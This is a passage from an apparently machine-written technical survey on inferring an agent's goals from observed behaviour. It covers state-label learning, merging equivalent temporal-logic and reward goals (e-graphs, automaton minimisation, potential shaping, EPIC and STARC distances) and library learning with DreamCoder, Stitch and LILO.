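The solver fills in the same transition tables as in the earlier method, plus a table that gives each state's label. For the patrol task, labelling the 16 squares multiplies the $4^{16}$ possible machines by $4^{15}$ rather than $4^{16}$, because the solver can fix the first square's label without loss of generality. The total is about $5\times 10^{18}$ combinations.

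In the paper's other task, a warehouse robot on a 4-by-4 grid goes back and forth between a pickup square and a drop-off square while avoiding four dangerous ones. The table shows how many combinations of machine and labels fit the robot's behaviour as the observer sees longer histories:

| Task | Length of histories | Labelled machines that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Pickup and drop-off | 3 | over 150,000 |
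| Pickup and drop-off | 9 | 12 |
| Patrol | 6 | 1,152 |
| Patrol | 9 | 36 |

The final 12 and the final 36 are all renamings of the correct answer. The patrol task has 36 because there are six ways to name the nodes and six to name the labels. Histories of six steps were enough to identify the patrol machine when the labels were known, so also learning the labels required histories three steps longer. The method also worked when the researchers gave the rooms irregular shapes.

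In the warehouse, it put the pickup square, the drop-off square and the four dangerous squares into three separate groups, and all the other squares into a fourth. It can't name the groups, so an observer learns that four squares play the same part in the robot's goal but has to work out what they have in common.

### Choosing which histories to compare

Three extra steps of history require much more computation. At length nine, the patrol task has about 382,000 histories and more than 414 million pairs that must end in different nodes. Even Shehab and colleagues' exhaustive version gave the solver only a random sample of these pairs, 5,000 for each final square.

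The active version described earlier needs far fewer pairs, because it looks for those that split the remaining candidates. To find them, it takes a sample of candidates and gives each pair of histories the score

$$\min\{\text{number that send both to the same node},\ \text{number that send them to different nodes}\}.$$

With 200 candidates, a pair that splits them evenly scores 100, and a pair on which they all agree scores 0. The method checks the agent's choices only after the highest-scoring pairs.

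Going from length six to length 13 in the patrol task takes at most 1,750 checks, with at most 250 at each length. Samples of 200 candidates gave the 96.6% success rate mentioned earlier, while samples of 100 gave 83.3%. The method stored 292,000 pairs instead of 414 million. Nearly all of the stored pairs came from the complete set of short histories it began with.

Careful selection mattered even more in the warehouse. Starting from histories of three steps and using samples of 100, the active version had narrowed to the 12 correct answers by length 12 in all 15 trials. Random pairs gave no useful constraint even by length 20.

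These worlds have only 16 states, and the method assumes an optimal agent, a known environment and exact probabilities for the agent's choices after any history. Shehab and colleagues describe the work as a foundation rather than a complete practical method. They suggest estimating the probabilities from recorded trajectories, which would bring back the problem of false constraints caused by chance differences.

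The label table also covers only the states listed in it. If somebody added a seventeenth square to the warehouse, the table would have no entry for it, and the observer couldn't tell whether the robot would avoid it. To predict behaviour in a new place, the observer needs a rule that derives labels from features that the old and new states share.

### The features underneath

The argument about labels also applies to those features. If two states have the same features, any predicate computed from the features has the same truth value in both, so no goal can distinguish the states. Learned predicates therefore move the bottleneck to the features. Baert and colleagues, for example, first crop each video frame to the tabletop, where the blocks are. A similar crop around the maze would remove the inventory display, and later clustering could not recover it.

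Moving the bottleneck is still worthwhile because an uncropped image of the maze contains the gem and the inventory display even if nobody has thought about them, so an observer can find the relevant predicate later. But rich features allow far more predicates than anyone can test. Even 16 states allow $2^{16}=65{,}536$ yes-or-no predicates, so every method needs a way to choose among them. Baert and colleagues choose by how often the demonstrator visits similar states, and Wang and colleagues by what helps a planner. Shehab and colleagues choose by what changes the agent's behaviour, which comes closest to what an observer of an unfamiliar agent needs, but so far their method works only in worlds small enough to list every state.

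Better labels also don't make up for missing data. "Can be picked up" describes what happens when the agent touches an object, so a still image of a gem may not show whether the label applies. A method that learns from the effects of actions, as Wang and colleagues' does, could discover that gems and keys both disappear from the floor when the agent touches them, but it would need recordings from a maze with a gem in it.

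## When different expressions are the same goal

Missing predicates can make two different goals look the same. The opposite problem is that a grammar can have many expressions for one goal, so the number of expressions overstates how many goals it covers. Of the toy grammar's 84 expressions of size three, 24 are equivalent to shorter ones. For any of the four predicates *p*, "not not *p*", "*p* and *p*", "*p* or *p*" and "*p* until *p*" all mean *p*. "Eventually eventually *p*" means "eventually *p*", and "always always *p*" means "always *p*".

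The other 60 contain duplicates too. In this table, *p* and *q* are different predicates:

| Expressions | Number | Distinct meanings |
|---|---|---|
| "Not eventually *p*" and "always not *p*" | 8 | 4 |
| "Not always *p*" and "eventually not *p*" | 8 | 4 |
| "Eventually always *p*" and "always eventually *p*" | 8 | 8 on infinite trajectories, 4 on finite ones |
| "*p* and *q*" | 12 | 6 |
| "*p* or *q*" | 12 | 6 |
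| "*p* until *q*" | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 60 | 40 or 36 |

"Eventually always *p*" and "always eventually *p*" differ only if the trajectory never ends. If *p* alternates between true and false forever, it always becomes true again but never stays true. On a trajectory with a last step, both expressions mean that *p* is true on that step. Episodes in the maze end, so the 84 expressions add only 36 goals to the shorter ones. Twelve of those join two predicates with "and" or "or" and describe only the starting state. The other 24 depend on what the agent does.

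Richer grammars produce even more duplicates. For one grammar of mathematical formulas, *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2024) counts 80,407 unique expressions up to length ten and about 50 times as many expression trees. *Improving Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression with Equality Graphs* (2025) cites a count showing that only around 40% of the formulas a genetic search visited were unique.

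### What counts as the same

An observer who wants to merge duplicates has to decide what "the same goal" means. There are at least four options, from the strictest to the loosest:

| Two goals are the same if they have | Example of a merger | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| The same text after rewriting | "Not not *holding*" and "*holding*" | Rewrite rules and e-graphs |
| The same meaning on all trajectories | "Eventually always *opened*" and "always eventually *opened*", in episodes that end | Automaton minimisation |
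| The same optimal policy in one environment | "Collect keys" and "collect anything that can be picked up", in mazes without gems | Reward canonicalisation, which finds some of these pairs |
| The same score on the observed data | "One point per key" and "one point per chest", if the agent opened a chest with every key | Observational equivalence |

Two goals with the same optimal policy can get different scores if the observer assumes the agent sometimes makes mistakes. For example, doubling every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but for a Boltzmann-rational agent it is equivalent to doubling $\beta$, which makes mistakes rarer.

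### Rewriting expressions

A rewrite rule replaces one expression with another that means the same, such as "not not $\varphi$" with $\varphi$. Applying only the rules that shorten an expression can miss a simplification. For example, replacing "not always" with "eventually not" turns "not always not *opened*" into "eventually not not *opened*", which is no shorter, but removing the double negation then gives "eventually *opened*".

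An e-graph keeps the old expression alongside the new one after each rewrite, so the observer doesn't have to choose which rule to apply first. It stores classes of equal expressions, and each entry in a class is an operator applied to other classes. Suppose class 1 contains *holding* and class 2 contains "not class 1". The double-negation rule adds "not class 2" to class 1. With these three entries, class 1 represents *holding* with any even number of "nots" in front of it, and "eventually class 1" covers "eventually" applied to all of them. Adding entries until the rules produce nothing new is called equality saturation. The observer can then take the smallest expression in each class as its canonical form.

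Researchers developed e-graphs in the late 1970s for automated theorem proving. Willsey, Nandi and colleagues made them faster in *egg* (2020) and released an open-source library. The search in *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025) adds a formula's equivalent forms to the e-graph before evaluating the formula. If it proposes $\log\theta+\log x$, it evaluates the shorter $\log(\theta x)$ instead.

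Saturation can take too long, so the 2024 count of unique formulas stopped after a fixed number of rounds but still caught most of the duplicates. A designer can also prevent some duplicates in advance by restricting the grammar. *Symbolic Regression by Exhaustive Search* (2021) does this and removes the remaining duplicates by hashing. In the toy grammar, requiring the two predicates around "and" or "or" to be in alphabetical order would remove 12 of the 84 expressions.

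The rules must be valid for the type of trajectory being used. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) identifies formulas whose equivalence doesn't depend on whether trajectories are finite or infinite, such as "(eventually *p*) or (eventually *q*)" and "eventually (*p* or *q*)". But a rule that replaces "always eventually" with "eventually always" is safe only if every episode ends.

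### Comparing meanings directly

Two formulas can mean the same thing even if the rules never turn one into the other. For episodes that end, an observer can check this by translating each formula into a deterministic finite automaton and minimising it, which means deleting the nodes that no trajectory reaches and merging any two nodes that accept exactly the same continuations. The formulas have the same meaning exactly when their minimal automata are identical apart from node names.

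"Eventually always *opened*" and "always eventually *opened*" produce the same two-node machine, which moves to the accepting node whenever *opened* is true and to the other node whenever *opened* is false. "(Not *opened*) until *nokeys*" needs three nodes, one each for when the condition is undecided, satisfied and broken.

The automaton can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula, so this is practical only for short goals. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) instead searches for the shortest trajectory that satisfies one formula and violates the other. Its worst case is also doubly exponential, but the search can stop as soon as it finds a difference, and it can skip trajectories that are impossible in the environment. "Eventually *nokeys*" and "eventually always *nokeys*" differ only if a key reappears after all the keys are gone.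 If keys never reappear, no possible trajectory separates the two formulas, so the observer can merge them for this game. They would become different goals if a new level allowed keys to reappear.

No algorithm can decide in every case whether two reward programs always return the same output, so an observer has to compare their outputs on a sample of states or trajectories.

### Rewards that differ only in bookkeeping

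Numerical rewards have their own duplicates. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that two changes never alter the optimal policy. One is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. The other is potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state and rewards changes in it:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

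Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the added rewards sum to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent's choices don't affect $\Phi(s_0)$, and they don't affect $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ either if the potential is zero in every state where an episode can end. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may lead the agent to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

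Shaping can make a reward look like a different goal. Suppose the maze agent earns 1 for each chest, the discount factor is 0.9 and the potential is 0.5 for every key the agent holds. The agent then earns 0.45 for picking up its first key, loses 0.05 on each further step it holds that key, and earns 0.5 when it uses the key to open a chest. A reader would probably conclude that the agent values keys and chests about equally. But the best policy is the same as with a reward of 1 per chest, provided the last step of the episode subtracts the potential of any unused keys. If the designer forgets that deduction, the agent gains overall from an unused key, and the goal has changed.

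### What behaviour can identify

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, asked how closely an observer could identify a reward with unlimited data. A reward is partially identifiable if the data narrow it down to a set of rewards but no further. They worked out this set for several sources of data:

| What the observer knows | Changes to the reward that the observer can't detect |
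|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| The action probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational agent with a known $\beta$ | Potential shaping and redistribution between outcomes |
| A person's noisy choices between any two possible stretches of behaviour | Changes to the rewards for impossible steps |

Redistribution between outcomes changes the rewards for the possible results of an action but keeps their average the same. If a lever drops a key half the time, an agent that earns 1 for a key and 0 for no key has the same reason to pull it as an agent that earns 0.5 either way.

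Unlike a perfect agent's choices, a Boltzmann-rational agent's mistakes can show how much better the best action is than the others, because the more reward a mistake loses, the less often the agent makes it. An observer who knows $\beta$ can therefore detect a change in the reward's scale. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends a similar result to continuous states and actions.

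Skalse and colleagues consider the ambiguity harmless if every reward in the set leads to the same answer for the task. This is usually true for copying the agent in the same environment, but not for predicting its behaviour in a new one. Suppose the lever always drops a key in training but drops a gem in a new maze. The reward for getting a gem from the lever never affected the agent's choices in training, so it could be anything. More generally, they proved that if an action has a different effect in the new environment, a reward that fits the training behaviour perfectly can give that action any expected value.

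The theorem lets the reward for each step vary independently. A goal grammar doesn't, because a short formula or program applies the same conditions in both mazes and so can't assign an arbitrary value to a gem from a lever. This restriction lets the observer make predictions, but their accuracy depends on the grammar and its prior.

Choosing a canonical form doesn't remove the ambiguity. For an agent that maximises reward plus entropy, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that one reward that fits the agent's behaviour is the logarithm of its own action probabilities. An agent that goes left 98.2% of the time would get −0.018 for left and −4.018 for right. This reward is convenient for statistical work, but it only restates what the agent did. "Collect keys" also fits, and would be much better for predicting behaviour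 in another maze.

### A canonical reward

To merge rewards that differ only by shaping, an observer needs a formula that gives all of them the same result. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, provide one as part of a method called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison):

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

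$S$ and $S'$ are states drawn independently from the same distribution, and $A$ is a randomly drawn action. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving the current state and adds the discounted average for leaving the next one. The last term adjusts for the overall average. A higher potential in the current state lowers the reward for every step out of it by the same amount, so subtracting the average of those rewards cancels the change.

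EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between two canonical rewards over a sample of steps, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling a reward doesn't change the distance.

As an invented example, suppose a robot is either on or off a recharging tile, and the discount factor is 0.5. One reward function gives 1 for every step that ends on the tile. Shaping it with a potential of 2 on the tile and 0 off it produces a function that gives 2 for arriving, −2 for leaving and 0 otherwise. A different function rewards only arriving, with no penalty for leaving.

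| Step | Be on the tile | Same, shaped | Arrive on the tile | Canonical form of "be", shaped or not | Canonical form of "arrive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off to off | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| Off to on | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| On to on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| On to off | 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.125 |

For the shaped reward, the average for leaving the "on" state is −1, the average for leaving "off" is 1, and the overall average is 0. The canonical value of stepping onto the tile is therefore $2+0.5\times(-1)-1-0.5\times 0=0.5$.

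Before canonicalisation, the shaped reward correlates more strongly with "arrive" (0.82) than with "be" (0.71), the reward it was derived from. After canonicalisation, its distance is 0 from "be" and 0.53 from "arrive". The distinction between "be" and "arrive" matters because a robot rewarded for being on the tile stays there, while one rewarded for arriving keeps stepping off and on again. Their behaviour would look the same if every recorded episode ended on arrival.

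EPIC is stricter than comparing optimal policies in one environment. In a 3-by-3 gridworld, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards that have the same optimal policy if the agent always moves where it intends. If the agent sometimes slips, the optimal policy for one of the rewards takes a detour to avoid a heavy penalty. EPIC distinguishes the two rewards, assigning them a distance of 0.27.

They also compared learned rewards with the true reward in a maze. Agents trained on two learned rewards, at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward, did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward itself, while agents trained on a third, at 0.78, did much worse. The ordering roughly held when the wall was moved, with the two closer rewards still working well and the distant one still failing.

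The measured distance between two rewards depends on which steps the observer samples. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near a spot across the maze, where it is higher than at the real goal. Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017 over a random agent's steps and 0.00005 over an expert's, because neither agent visited the spot often. The distance rose to 0.397 over a mixture of both agents' behaviour, which sometimes got round the wall and then strayed from the goal. An observer who compared the rewards only along the expert's path would have merged them, although agents trained on Mirage did very badly.

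### Distances for a particular environment

EPIC's averages include steps that can't happen, such as jumping across the maze. According to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), this causes errors with learned rewards, whose values for such steps may be meaningless. The paper's alternative, DARD, averages over steps that are closer to possible ones. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out that a 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of starting square, action and destination, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. They add more averages to the formula so that the distance stays reliable when the sample covers few of the possible steps.

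Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances between reward functions for a known environment. A STARC distance first removes shaping and redistribution between outcomes, then divides out the scale and measures the difference that remains. It is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees that a policy optimised for one reward loses little under the other, while a large distance means the loss can be large.

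In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, distance correlated with the actual loss at 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and at 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance. In a continuous robot-arm task, however, two equivalent rewards had an estimated distance of 0.90 instead of 0 because of sampling error. The estimated distance was 1.26 for a reward with a second target and 1.71 for one with the opposite goal. The ranking was correct, but merging only goals with a distance near zero would have missed the duplicate.

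Skalse and colleagues say STARC distances take little computation. But Nyanhongo and colleagues object that the main version needs a value function (the expected return from each state under some policy), and that estimating it can take about as much work as learning a policy.

A distance between goals also helps with near-duplicates. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems where language models write reward code. It finds that most of this code consists of weighted sums and that later rounds mainly adjust the weights, so twenty such programs may represent only a few candidate goals.

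### Merging goals that fit the same data

The loosest way to merge goals is to compare what they return on the recorded data. Two programs are observationally equivalent if they produce the same output on every example. *Efficient Bottom-Up Synthesis for Programs with Local Variables* (2023) traces this idea to work by Hennessy and Milner in 1980. A bottom-up search builds large programs out of small ones and keeps only one program for each pattern of outputs. In an arithmetic example from *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (2026), several thousand expressions have only a few dozen patterns of outputs.

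*EcoSearch* (2024) explains why a search loses no solution on the examples when it discards programs whose outputs match those of a lower-cost program. A large program's outputs depend only on the outputs of its parts, so replacing a part with a lower-cost one that has the same outputs gives an equivalent program that costs no more.

That argument holds for temporal formulas only if the outputs include the truth value at every step. If *holding* and *opened* are both false at step 0 of every trajectory, comparing them at that step alone would merge them and lose "eventually *opened*". The argument is harder to apply to reward programs, because variables can change as the code runs. *The SemGuS Toolkit* (2024) notes that the inputs to a fragment of such a program may differ from the inputs to the whole, so there is no easy way to tell whether two fragments are equivalent.

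Inverse planning scores depend on what the agent could have done instead, so two goals should not be merged just because the observed behavior satisfies both. In the earlier route example, merging them this way would have discarded either "A and C" or "A then C" before the planner could compare them.

Even a correct merger is safe only for the data behind it. Suppose the observer of the keys-and-chests agent compares goals by the points they would award per episode. The numbers of keys and chests below come from the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, and the agent's results are invented:

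| Maze | One point per key | One point per chest | One point per item picked up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: 3 keys, 10 chests | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Test: 10 keys, 3 chests | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Test with a gem, which the agent takes | 10 | 3 | 11 |

All three goals award the same number of points in training, so a search that merges them would keep only one, perhaps "one point per chest". When the agent collects ten keys in the first test, the search has already dropped the goal that best explains this, along with any goals built from it, such as a weighted sum of keys and chests. The observer would probably conclude that the agent wants chests and wastes time on keys. Merging makes the search faster, but it removes the distinction that goal misgeneralization depends on.

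If the observer scored each action with a planner, it could distinguish keys from chests sooner, but it would still need the gem to distinguish the other two goals.

### Keeping the classes and splitting them

The observer can store every member of a class but plan for only one representative, which keeps the speed without losing the alternatives. As in an e-graph, each class can record how its members are built from other classes, for example "class 2 and class 5", so the members don't have to be written out in full. Finite tree automata, which program synthesis already uses alongside observational equivalence, can store large sets of programs this way.

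When new data arrive, the observer recalculates the outputs and splits any class whose members' outputs now differ. The first test in the table would split "one point per chest" from the class, and the gem would separate the other two goals. Each new class needs its own planning run, and its members keep the priors they had before the merger.

Storing equivalence classes takes memory. Bathie and colleagues note that observational equivalence becomes rarer with more or longer trajectories, so the benefit of storing them shrinks as the data grow. An observer without enough memory can discard the duplicates and repeat the search whenever new data arrive, though this takes more computation.

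The observer can also look for data that will split a class. The search for distinguishing trajectories, described above for pairs of formulas, looks for a trajectory that satisfies one goal but not the other. In practice, the search limits the number of actions, so failing to find such a trajectory doesn't prove that the goals are the same. Even when one exists, the agent's behavior may not reveal which goal it has, because an agent with either goal might take a route that satisfies both. The observer needs an environment where the two goals make different routes optimal, such as a maze with a gem some way off the path to the last key.

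### Duplicates and the prior

Duplicates also affect how probable a goal is before the agent acts. The earlier prior gave each predicate in the toy grammar a probability of 0.16 and each operator 0.06. Two goals of size four then have equally probable expressions:

- "(Not *opened*) until *nokeys*", which has a prior of about 0.00009
- "Eventually (*holding* and *opened*)", which has the same prior

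But the second goal can also be written as "eventually (*opened* and *holding*)". Counting only these shortest forms, it has twice the total prior of the first goal, simply because the order of the words around "and" doesn't matter. Earlier, these two goals were among the shortest that separated the good trajectories from the bad ones, so in a close case the extra factor of two could decide between them.

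The effect grows quickly. The number of ways to join $k$ different conditions with "and" is

$$\frac{(2k-2)!}{(k-1)!},$$

counting both the order of the conditions and the grouping. This gives 2 ways for two conditions, 12 for three, 120 for four and 1,680 for five. Since every extra condition makes each expression less probable, long lists don't necessarily become likely, but the penalty for length is much weaker than the rule probabilities suggest.

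When several expressions describe the same goal, two search methods can give different answers with the same grammar and data. A method that samples expressions finds a goal in proportion to the total probability of all its expressions. A method that enumerates expressions, discards duplicates and scores each remaining expression by its own prior counts only one expression per goal. To match the sampler, it would have to add each duplicate's prior to that of the equivalent expression it keeps. To base each goal's prior on its shortest expression instead, the sampler would have to correct for the number of equivalent expressions.

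Which prior is better depends on where the agent's goal came from. If a person or a program arrived at it by randomly combining the same building blocks, a goal that can be written in more ways was more likely to come up, so the extra weight belongs in the prior. If the duplicates come only from the notation, as with the order of words around "and", the extra weight carries no information about the agent. A trained network may also have many parameter settings that produce the same behaviour, which could make some goals more likely to emerge from training. But there is no obvious reason for the number of such settings to match the number of ways to write the goal in the observer's grammar.

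## Growing the language by library learning

Removing duplicates makes a search faster, but long goals remain impractical to find because each extra symbol still multiplies the number of expressions. Library learning looks for fragments that recur across the goals an observer has already found, names the useful ones, and adds the names to the language. Goals that contain these fragments can then be written with fewer symbols, so a search that tries short expressions first reaches them sooner.

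### Compression in the toy grammar

The gridworld with lava and water makes a convenient example. Suppose the observer keeps the six operators of the toy grammar but uses the predicates *lava*, *water*, *dry* and *recharge*, each true when the agent is on that kind of tile. There are still four predicates, so there are as many expressions of each size as before. The observer has already inferred the goals of four agents, and two fragments of size five recur in them:

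- *safe*, short for "always not (*lava* or *water*)"
- *errand*, short for "eventually (*dry* and eventually *recharge*)"

The table shows the size of each goal before and after the observer names these fragments.

| Goal | No names | With *safe* | With *safe* and *errand* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never touch lava or water, and eventually recharge | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Never touch lava or water, and eventually visit a drying tile | 8 | 4 | 4 |
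| Visit a drying tile and then recharge | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Visit a drying tile and then recharge, and never touch lava | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Definitions in the library | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 27 | 24 |

Each name earns its place because the total falls even after counting the definition. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, write this objective as

$$f^*=\arg\min_f\;|f|+\sum_{\pi}|\text{rewrite}(\pi)|,$$

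where $|f|$ is the size of the new fragment and the sum covers every known program $\pi$, rewritten to use it. A fragment of size $k$ that occurs $m$ times saves $m(k-1)-k$ symbols. Two uses of a size-five fragment save 3 symbols, while a single use costs 1, so a fragment that occurs only once is never worth naming.

A fifth agent's goal is to visit a drying tile and then recharge without ever touching lava or water. In the original language this goal has size eleven, and there are about 1.3 billion expressions of that size and 169 million smaller ones. With the two names added, the goal becomes "*safe* and *errand*", which has size three. The extended language has 162 expressions of that size and 24 smaller ones.

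### DreamCoder's cycle

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, present a system that extends its own programming language while it solves problems. A typical task $x$ is a handful of inputs and outputs, and the system has to write a program $\rho$ that turns one into the other. It repeats three phases:

1. **Solving.** With the library $L$ fixed, it searches for programs with a high value of $P(x\mid\rho)\,P(\rho\mid L)$, and keeps up to five per task. A neural network looks at the task and decides which programs to try first.
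2. **Compressing.** It looks for the library that maximises
$$P(L)\prod_x \max_{\rho'}P(x\mid\rho')\,P(\rho'\mid L),$$
where $\rho'$ ranges over different ways of writing the programs it found for $x$.
3. **Training the proposer.** The network learns to predict which program solves which task. Half of its training tasks are real ones that the system has solved, and the other half come from running random programs written with the current library.

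The negative logarithm of the formula in the second phase is a sum of lengths, much like the one in the toy example. The maximum over $\rho'$ matters because two programs may share a fragment that appears only after rewriting. For example, one program in the paper doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number. Some of the roughly $10^{14}$ ways of rewriting them reveal a shared fragment, "do this to every element". DreamCoder stores all these versions in a compact structure related to an e-graph.

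Given ten minutes per problem, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems before learning and 79.6% afterwards. In drawing and tower building, it solved nearly all the test tasks, while no alternative solved more than 60%. Its program for sorting a list makes five calls to library functions. The same program makes 32 calls when written in the starting language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute force would need more than $10^{72}$ years to find it.

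They also estimate the difficulty of a search as roughly breadth to the power of depth, where depth is the size of the program and breadth is the number of likely choices at each point. A library reduces depth but increases breadth. In the toy example, the two names raise the number of symbols from 10 to 12 and cut the size of the fifth agent's goal from 11 to 3, so the estimate drops from $10^{11}$ to 1,728. The neural network then reduces breadth by making most choices unlikely.

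To apply this cycle to goals, an observer would let $x$ be an agent's trajectories and obtain $P(x\mid\rho)$ from inverse planning. The solving phase would be much slower because testing each candidate goal requires running a planner, whereas DreamCoder can test a program by running it on a few examples.

### Faster compression

*Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) replaces the compression phase with a tool called Stitch. Stitch starts from a blank fragment and fills it in one symbol at a time, rather than rewriting all the programs first. Adding a symbol never increases the number of places where the fragment fits, so the total size of the code in those places is an upper limit on what any completed version could save.

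In the four solved goals, "always …" matches three expressions, which contain 5, 5 and 3 symbols. No fragment that begins with "always" can therefore save more than 13 symbols, and Stitch would drop all such fragments if it had already found one that saved more. "… until …" matches nothing, so Stitch would drop it immediately.

This made compression 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than in DreamCoder and used about a hundredth of the memory. The libraries were usually as good or better, although DreamCoder sometimes did better on list problems. Bowers and colleagues then tried eight collections of 250 longer programs, for which DreamCoder found no fragments in several hours. Stitch took at most 77 seconds on average to learn a library for any of them. It learned from 80% of each collection, and its libraries made the other 20% between 2.55 and 11.57 times shorter, nearly as much as the programs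 it had learned from. The libraries therefore worked well on new programs of the same kind, but they weren't tested on other kinds.

Stitch compares the text of programs, not their meaning, so it fails to match "*lava* or *water*" in one goal with "*water* or *lava*" in another. An observer should therefore put goals into canonical form before running Stitch. *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026) contrasts Stitch with tools that search for shared fragments inside an e-graph. Those tools recognise equivalent expressions, while Stitch guarantees that the fragments it finds are optimal.

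Compression can also preserve coincidences. If two agents happened to avoid the same square, the library might gain a named fragment about that square. *ReLay* (2026), which learns a library for laying out analogue circuits, partly guards against this by building a specific value into a fragment only if the value occurs in that position in at least three programs. Otherwise, it leaves a blank for the user to fill.

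### Adding a language model

LILO, a system by Grand and colleagues, gives a language model the current library, some solved examples and an English description of the new task, and the model writes candidate programs to solve it. An ordinary search looks for more programs, Stitch compresses the results, and a language model names and describes each new fragment. The table shows the average percentage of test tasks solved over three runs.

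| Method | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder, with language guidance | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model and search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| LILO | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

Most of the gain in text editing came from the language model, which already had concepts such as "vowel". Drawing is the only domain where LILO has a sizeable lead over the version without a library, but LILO's results there varied so much (a standard deviation of 22 points) that three runs are too few to tell whether the lead is real.

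Another test gives better evidence that the library itself helps. Grand and colleagues froze each final library and ran a search with no language model or English descriptions. This search solved 22% of the text-editing tasks, 29% of the scene questions and 1% of the drawings with the original language, compared with 64%, 93% and 41% with LILO's library.

When fragments had labels such as "fn_42", the language model's average success in text editing fell from 76% to 53%, which was worse than having no library. Descriptive names raised it to 63%. Some of the descriptions were wrong. One described a drawing function as doubling a length that stayed constant. Someone reading a library of goal fragments should therefore check the definitions.

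LILO also has the advantage of English task descriptions, which can almost state the program, as in "If there is a vowel, replace it with s". An observer of an unfamiliar agent has no such description of the agent's goal, because the goal is what the observer is trying to find out.

### Named fragments, operators and predicates

An observer can extend a goal language in three ways:

| Addition | Example | Effect |
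|---|---|---|
| Named fragment | *safe* | Shortens some goals but adds no new ones |
| Operator | "At least twice" | Combines existing predicates in new ways |
| Predicate | "Can be picked up" | Distinguishes states that had the same label |

Named fragments add no new goals because an observer can always replace a name with its definition. Suppose a library contains the names $f_1,\dots,f_k$, in the order the system learned them, and each definition uses only the original symbols and earlier names. Replacing every $f_k$ in an expression with its definition preserves the expression's meaning, because a name is true at exactly the same steps as its definition. It also eliminates $f_k$, because the definition uses only earlier names. Repeating this for $f_{k-1}$ and so on down to $f_1$ leaves an expression in the original symbols, so the original language could already express the goal. The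 same argument covers fragments with blanks, since the observer can fill the blanks while replacing the name.

The proof doesn't limit how long the expanded expression is. If each name uses the previous one twice, the expanded size roughly doubles with each new name, so the tenth name can stand for more than a thousand symbols. A goal may therefore be expressible in the original language but far too long for any search to find there.

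A new operator can add goals without any new predicates. For example, two agents in the keys-and-chests maze might both have plenty of keys, but one opens a single chest and the other opens two on consecutive steps. If their labels otherwise match, the only difference is that *opened* stays true for one step longer in the second trajectory. None of the toy grammar's operators depends on how long a label lasts, so the two trajectories satisfy the same expressions. An "at least twice" operator, which counts the steps on which a condition is true, distinguishes them.

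The earlier pair of agents, one of which picked up a gem, had identical labels, so only a new predicate can separate them.

### Does the system reuse its library?

A library can grow without becoming more useful. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined two language-model systems for mathematics, TroVE and LEGO-Prover, and found that neither directly reused the tools it had learned. Earlier evaluations had relied heavily on accuracy, which can improve without such reuse, so the paper recommends observing how a system uses its library.

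GRACE, the system that evolves reward code in Python, provides some evidence of this kind. When it evolved a single reward for many BabyAI tasks, Sapora and colleagues counted the new modules in each generation and how often the code called existing ones. The search created many modules early on, but the rate dropped sharply after generation 10. The code rarely called a module named *Goal*, which summarises a set of goals, until a reorganisation at generation 30, and called it heavily afterwards. A function that returns the agent's position was reused at least five times.

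These counts show that the reward code has shared parts, but some of the reuse may be inherited. GRACE makes each new program by editing an old one, so a function can survive simply because no edit removed it. The counts don't show whether the shared modules made the rewards more accurate. They also don't show that the system could express more, since GRACE could write any of these functions in Python from the beginning.

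*Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (2026) reports that sharing one library across problems led to better results than keeping a separate library for each, especially with larger computing budgets. A consolidation step also turned fragments written for one task into more general ones. In theorem proving, *VeriBase* (2026) describes DreamProver, which follows a cycle like DreamCoder's but collects lemmas instead of program fragments.

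### Patterns from simulation traces

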